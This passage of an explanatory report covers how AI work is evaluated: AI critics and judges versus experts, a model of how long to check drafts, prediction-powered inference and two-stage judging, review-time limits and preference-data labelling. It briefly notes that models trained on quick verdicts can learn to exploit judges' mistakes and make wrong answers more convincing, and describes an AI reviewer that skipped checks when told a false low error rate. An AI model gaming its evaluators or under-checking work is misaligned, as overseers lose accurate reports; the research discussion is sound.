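ProofCouncil lost one problem to a technical fault. Of the nine it attempted, it passed six and ChatGPT alone passed four, so its extra checking may have helped. The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT alone, at 41 times the cost. Each system had only one run, and technical faults also disrupted Momus, so a repeat could easily change the ranking. Abouzaid and colleagues say the harnesses tried to check their citations, yet many bad citations remained, including false ones in ProofCouncil's solution about matroids.

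An AI critic may miss an error because it has the same weaknesses as the model that made the error. For this reason, *M2F* (2026), a project that translates mathematics textbooks and papers into Lean, uses AI reviewers only to sort statements and has a human expert approve the ones it relies on. In one batch of 59 statements in *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an automatic verdict on faithfulness matched the majority of human reviewers 54 times. That would be good enough for a first screening, but about one statement in twelve would have a label that most of the human reviewers would reject.

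### AI judges in place of experts

A cheaper option is to let AI give the verdict too. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested whether AI judges favour the same qualities as experts. The researchers had an LLM analyse 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy in two ways. The simple version used a single prompt. The structured version used a series of prompts instructing the model to identify hidden assumptions, look for what was missing, find patterns and argue against its own conclusions.

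AI judges based on Claude Opus 4.6 scored the structured analyses 16% to 32% higher than the simple ones, depending on the field. Judges based on GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 also scored them higher, but by smaller margins. But of four human experts who didn't know which version was which, two preferred the simple version because it was more concrete and more disciplined about facts, one preferred the structured version for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

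AI judges favored the structured version most strongly for bringing out assumptions. The experts who preferred the simple version saw those assumptions as things everyone in the field already knows. AI judges may count any unstated assumption as a discovery, even if it would teach a surgeon nothing new. The scoring criteria don't seem to explain the AI judges' preference, since AI judges given no criteria chose the structured version 96.2% of the time.

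Four people in three fields are far too few to establish what experts in general prefer. But fewer than three of the four chose the structured version, which would be unlikely if experts shared the AI judges' near-unanimous view. The agreement among the AI judges is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because models from different companies can share a bias, as Liu and colleagues' human coders did.

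An expert can check a critic's claim that a theorem lacks an assumption, but can't check an AI judge's preference for one report over another in the same way if the judge gives no reasons. A better test of these judges would have ten or more experts in each field mark which points in an analysis were true and which were new to them. If the analyses the AI judges preferred contained more points that were both true and new, the judges' preference for structure would be justified.

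## How much inspection a judgment needs

AI critics and better judges make checking easier, but someone still has to decide how much checking to do. The right amount depends on what the verdict is for, how hard the likely errors are to find, and how much harm a false positive would do. Anyone can see that a draft email sounds rude, and sending it does limited harm. A wrong total in a bid for a building contract is much easier to miss, and the company may end up building at a loss.

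The table gives the least inspection that each of the three views would probably accept for five purposes.

| Purpose of the verdict | Many quick comparisons | Careful expert reading | Use or execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring what people like | Quick votes from the intended users | The same, if nobody treats the result as a measure of accuracy | Votes from people who have already used the answer |
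| Ranking models | Thousands of quick votes, corrected for style | Expert comparisons on a sample of the prompts | Results on tasks that someone can run or test |
| Training a model | Quick votes from many users | Verdicts from trained judges who look up claims | Rewards from running the work against thorough tests |
| Claiming human-level work | A blind win rate near 50% against people's work | Blind expert comparison, plus a rating of whether each side's work is acceptable | Success rates when people put both sides' work to use |
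| Releasing work with serious consequences | Votes to choose the model, then a check of the work | An expert check of every item against its sources | Tests or a supervised trial, then monitoring |

The views are closest on the first purpose, learning what people prefer, because even a quick vote records a preference. Quick votes are adequate for ranking models that are far apart, but not when the models are close and one benefits from a bias that voters share. Training needs deeper verdicts than ranking, since a model can learn to exploit the judges' mistakes. For work with serious consequences, such as a contract, even a very good average doesn't show whether a particular piece of work is sound.

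### When checking pays

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a simple model of how long to check one piece of work. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q. Finding an error takes k minutes on average, fixing it takes R minutes, and missing it costs someone c minutes later. If the chance of still not having found the error falls exponentially with the time spent looking, checking pays only when q is above a threshold:

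q* = k / (c − R)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is k × ln(q / q*). The table applies this formula to an AI that makes an error in 10% of its drafts, where each error takes ten minutes to fix.

| Average time to find an error | Cost of a missed error | Best checking time | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 hours | 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| 20 minutes | 10 hours | 22 minutes | 3.4% |
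| 5 minutes | 100 hours | 24 minutes | 0.08% |

When errors are harder to find, it is worth checking for longer, and more of them still get through. In this model, a better AI mostly reduces checking time. The share of released drafts that are faulty stays at q* until the AI's error rate falls below q*, when checking is no longer worthwhile.

The model also assumes that the checker would eventually find the error. A lay rater might study a flawed proof for a week and never see the gap. In that case, more time would be wasted, and the proof needs a specialist or a tool such as Lean.

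### Two-stage judging

Estimating the average quality of a model's work doesn't require a close inspection of every item. Statisticians have long combined quick measurements of a large sample with careful measurements of a small one, a method called double sampling. Its recent form, prediction-powered inference, usually takes the quick verdicts from an AI model, but the same arithmetic works when they come from people.

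1. Collect quick verdicts on many outputs, say 1,000. Suppose the quick judges accept 700 and reject 300.
2. Pick 100 of the outputs at random and have experts check them thoroughly, without seeing the quick verdicts.
3. Compare the two kinds of verdict on those 100. Suppose the quick judges had accepted 75 and rejected 25, and the experts accept 51 of the 75 (68%) and 6 of the 25 (24%).
4. Apply these rates to the whole set. Since 68% of 700 is 476 and 24% of 300 is 72, about 548 of the 1,000 outputs, or 55%, are acceptable.

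The quick verdicts alone would have given 70%, and the 100 deep verdicts alone would have given 57%. The corrected figure is a little below 57% because, by chance, 75% of the outputs in the random subset looked good, compared with 70% in the whole set.

When judges give scores instead of accepting or rejecting, the same correction takes this form:

estimate = deep average + w × (quick average on all items − quick average on the subset)

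Here w is the slope of the line that best predicts deep scores from quick ones. In the example, w is 0.68 − 0.24 = 0.44, and 57 + 0.44 × (70 − 75) again gives about 55.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the paper that gave the method its name, tested it on several real datasets. It reports that in every one, the range calculated from uncorrected machine predictions missed the true value.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on machine translation, where they could compare each estimate with the human scores for a whole dataset. With uncorrected scores from one AI judge, intervals meant to contain the true difference between two systems 95% of the time did so only about 30% of the time. After correction, they did so close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals based on the human scores alone. With few human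 scores, the usual significance test could too often find differences that didn't exist, so they offer a more cautious test for small samples.

### What the quick verdicts add

The value of the quick verdicts depends on r, their correlation with deep verdicts on the same items. With N quick verdicts and n deep ones, the variance of the corrected average is

s²(1 − r²)/n + s²r²/N

where s² is the variance of the deep verdicts. The first term covers what quick verdicts can't predict, so only more deep verdicts will shrink it. The second shrinks as quick verdicts accumulate. The formula assumes the ideal value of w, which evaluators have to estimate in practice.

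Deep verdicts alone would give a variance of s²/n, so we can express the gain from the quick votes as a number of extra deep verdicts. With N = 1,000, n = 100 and r = 0.4, the variance is 0.00856s². About 117 deep verdicts alone would give the same variance, so the quick votes are equivalent to about 17 extra deep verdicts. If r is 0.7 instead, the variance is 0.00559s², and the quick votes are equivalent to about 79 extra deep verdicts.

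Suppose a quick vote takes two minutes and a deep verdict takes 109 minutes, the average for GDPval's graders. The 1,000 quick votes would then take 2,000 minutes. At r = 0.4, the equivalent 17 deep verdicts would take roughly the same time, about 1,850 minutes. At r = 0.7, the equivalent 79 would take about 8,600 minutes, more than four times as long as the votes. However, the two times come from very different work, and a person who spent two minutes on a deliverable that took a professional seven hours would probably produce a low r.

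Collecting more quick verdicts doesn't help much. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) give a rule of thumb that a very large supply of quick verdicts reduces the number of deep verdicts needed by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the two. They show that, for estimating an average, no unbiased method can do better in large samples with the same quick verdicts. With 100 deep verdicts and r = 0.4, even unlimited quick verdicts would add the equivalent of only 19 more deep ones.

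Collecting fewer quick votes can therefore be more efficient. At r = 0.4, the first 320 would take 640 minutes and add the equivalent of about 12 deep verdicts, saving roughly 1,300 minutes of deep inspection. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) works out the best way to divide a fixed budget between cheap and expensive ratings. If the cheap ratings are bad enough, the best division is to spend everything on the expensive ones.

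An evaluator can aim deep checks at the items where quick verdicts are most likely to be wrong, as long as every item has some known chance of a deep check and the analysis allows for that chance. If an item with a 10% chance is checked, the difference between its deep and quick verdicts counts ten times. An evaluator who just sent suspicious items to experts and averaged the results would make the model look worse than it is. Aiming the checks helps most when some items are much harder to judge than others and the evaluator can tell which ones.

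### How high the correlation can be

A correlation of 0.7 may be optimistic for quick verdicts on the best models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) examines right-or-wrong scoring. It proves that if a quick judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it is judging, unlimited quick verdicts can at most double the value of the deep ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71. In the paper's experiments, AI judges exceeded this limit only when strong models judged much weaker ones.

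Dorner and colleagues note that the mathematics also applies when crowd workers stand in for experts. Lay raters assessing a leading model's legal or scientific work in 2026 will often know less than the model, so the same limit could well apply to them.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a useful correlation. The two judges discussed earlier each accept 90% of outputs and agree on 86%, but the correlation between their verdicts is only about 0.22. This equals their kappa because they accept equally often. If one were the quick judge and the other the expert, 1,000 quick verdicts would add the equivalent of about five deep ones.

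Evaluators need to measure r again for each new model. Suppose, as before, that half of a model's answers are right and that quick judges accept 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then r is 0.61, and 1,000 quick verdicts add the equivalent of 51 deep ones to the original 100. If training on quick verdicts makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that judges accept 50% of them, r falls to 0.44 and 1,000 quick verdicts add the equivalent of only 21 deep ones. Deep verdicts on a new random subset of answers would reveal the drop.

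Rankings need repeated human judgment for a similar reason. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a way for sites like Arena to combine human votes with cheaper verdicts from an AI judge. It proves that unless the AI judge is perfect, a site must keep collecting some human votes on randomly chosen pairs of models.

Extra precision would be useful, because in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th. But Sargent and colleagues correct the AI judge towards ordinary human votes. If voters share a bias towards long answers, the corrected ranking will reproduce that bias more precisely. Removing it would require correcting the judge towards verdicts based on deep inspection.

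### Review time as a limit

Two-stage judging estimates how often a model's work is acceptable, but someone who wants to use a particular spreadsheet needs to know whether that spreadsheet is right. If a person has to review everything, the time spent reviewing limits how much time AI can save.

Lijo calculates this limit from GDPval's figures. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a deliverable. Even if the AI worked instantly and never made a mistake, an expert who reviewed everything could finish at most about 3.7 times faster (404/109). Allowing 4.5 minutes for GPT-5 to produce its draft lowers the limit to about 3.6. If the expert also redoes the task from scratch whenever GPT-5's draft isn't better than a professional's, the speedup falls to 1.12 times, the figure that Patwardhan and colleagues give for a single attempt.

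Review could take much less than 109 minutes. That is the average for experts grading a task for the first time, who had to read an unfamiliar request and compare the AI's work with a human version. A manager who wrote the request would need less time, and Patwardhan and colleagues expect review to speed up with practice. If review took half as long, the limit would rise to 7.4.

The comparison is also slightly biased against AI, because companies often review people's work too. If a supervisor spent 109 minutes reviewing the deliverable regardless of who made it, the human route would take 513 minutes and the limit would be about 4.7.

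Reviewing only a sample would save far more time. Checking one deliverable in four takes about 27 minutes per deliverable on average and raises the limit to nearly 15, but any errors in the other three reach the client. In Lijo's model, sampling makes sense only when the AI's error rate is below q*, and someone has to establish that first. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, a company would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

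An experiment with an AI reviewer shows how trusting an unverified error rate can lead a reviewer to check too little. Lijo gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 forty short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure, and let it look up the original company filings. No wrong figures got through when the prompt gave the true error rate. When the prompt instead gave a rate of 3%, the model looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Whenever the model missed an error, it had not looked up any line that would have exposed it. This is weak evidence about people, because the model was following costs set out in its prompt.

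Companies are already shortening review. At the software company that told its engineers to double their output, He and colleagues found that each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes that were reverted didn't rise, so much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, although many faults never lead to a revert.

### How builders of preference data divide their effort

Training data need less inspection than finished work, because one bad label among millions does little harm. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) closely checked a small part of a collection of 40 million preference pairs and used that part to guide automatic labelling of the rest. They trained their main reward models on the 26 million pairs that remained after selection.

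Human annotators verified a "gold" subset of the pairs. They had to check facts with a search engine and have an LLM run any code whose correctness was in question. They could consult LLMs but had to make the final decision themselves. The team trained a reward model on LLM-labelled pairs, tested it on the gold subset, and searched for more pairs like the ones it got wrong. LLMs then labelled these new pairs, using similar gold examples as a guide. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs, after which LLMs and reward models sorted the remaining millions without human help.

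The gold subset serves a different purpose from the random subset in two-stage judging. It is used to teach the automatic labellers, and the search for new pairs deliberately favours cases that are difficult for the reward model. That is sensible for training, but their error rate would not be a fair estimate for the whole collection.

The team also ran one of the few tests in which the same people judged at different depths. The annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs, with more help each time, and the team used each set to improve the same starting model.

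| What the annotators had | Reward model's average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, LLMs and the full checking procedure | 74.2 |

The same annotators labelled all three sets, so differences in expertise can't explain these results. The sets contained different pairs, and before the test, reward models trained on them had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from plain reading could therefore be chance, but the 3.2-point gain from the full procedure is too large for that.

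This is good evidence that closer inspection produces better preference data. It doesn't show which part of the procedure helped, because the annotators gained a search engine and advice from strong LLMs at the same time. The scores measure how well the reward models choose between answers, which is only indirect evidence of the quality of a chatbot trained on them. LLM labelling without human examples improved the model by only 0.1 points, but the LLMs of 2026 are much stronger and might do better.

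### What an evaluation should disclose

Readers can't tell whether a verdict is deep enough for their purpose unless the evaluators publish some basic facts about it:

- How long judges spent on each item, with the spread as well as the average, since an average of ten minutes may include many verdicts that took ten seconds.
- What training or record the judges have in this kind of work.
- Which sources and tools they could use, and how often they used them.
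- How good the baseline is, preferably as the share of its work that the same judges find acceptable.
- How often a judge gives the same verdict on seeing an item again, as well as how often different judges agree.

GDPval is better than most evaluations on the first three points but falls short on the last two. For instance, its agreement figure compares different experts, so it can't show how consistent each expert is. Having the same experts repeat a few dozen comparisons a month later would measure this at little extra cost.

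An evaluation that corrects quick verdicts with deep ones should also report how the evaluators chose the subset, what value of r they measured, and on which models. A company that says its AI's work needs no review should publish how many pieces of that kind of work it has checked, how thoroughly, and how many were wrong.
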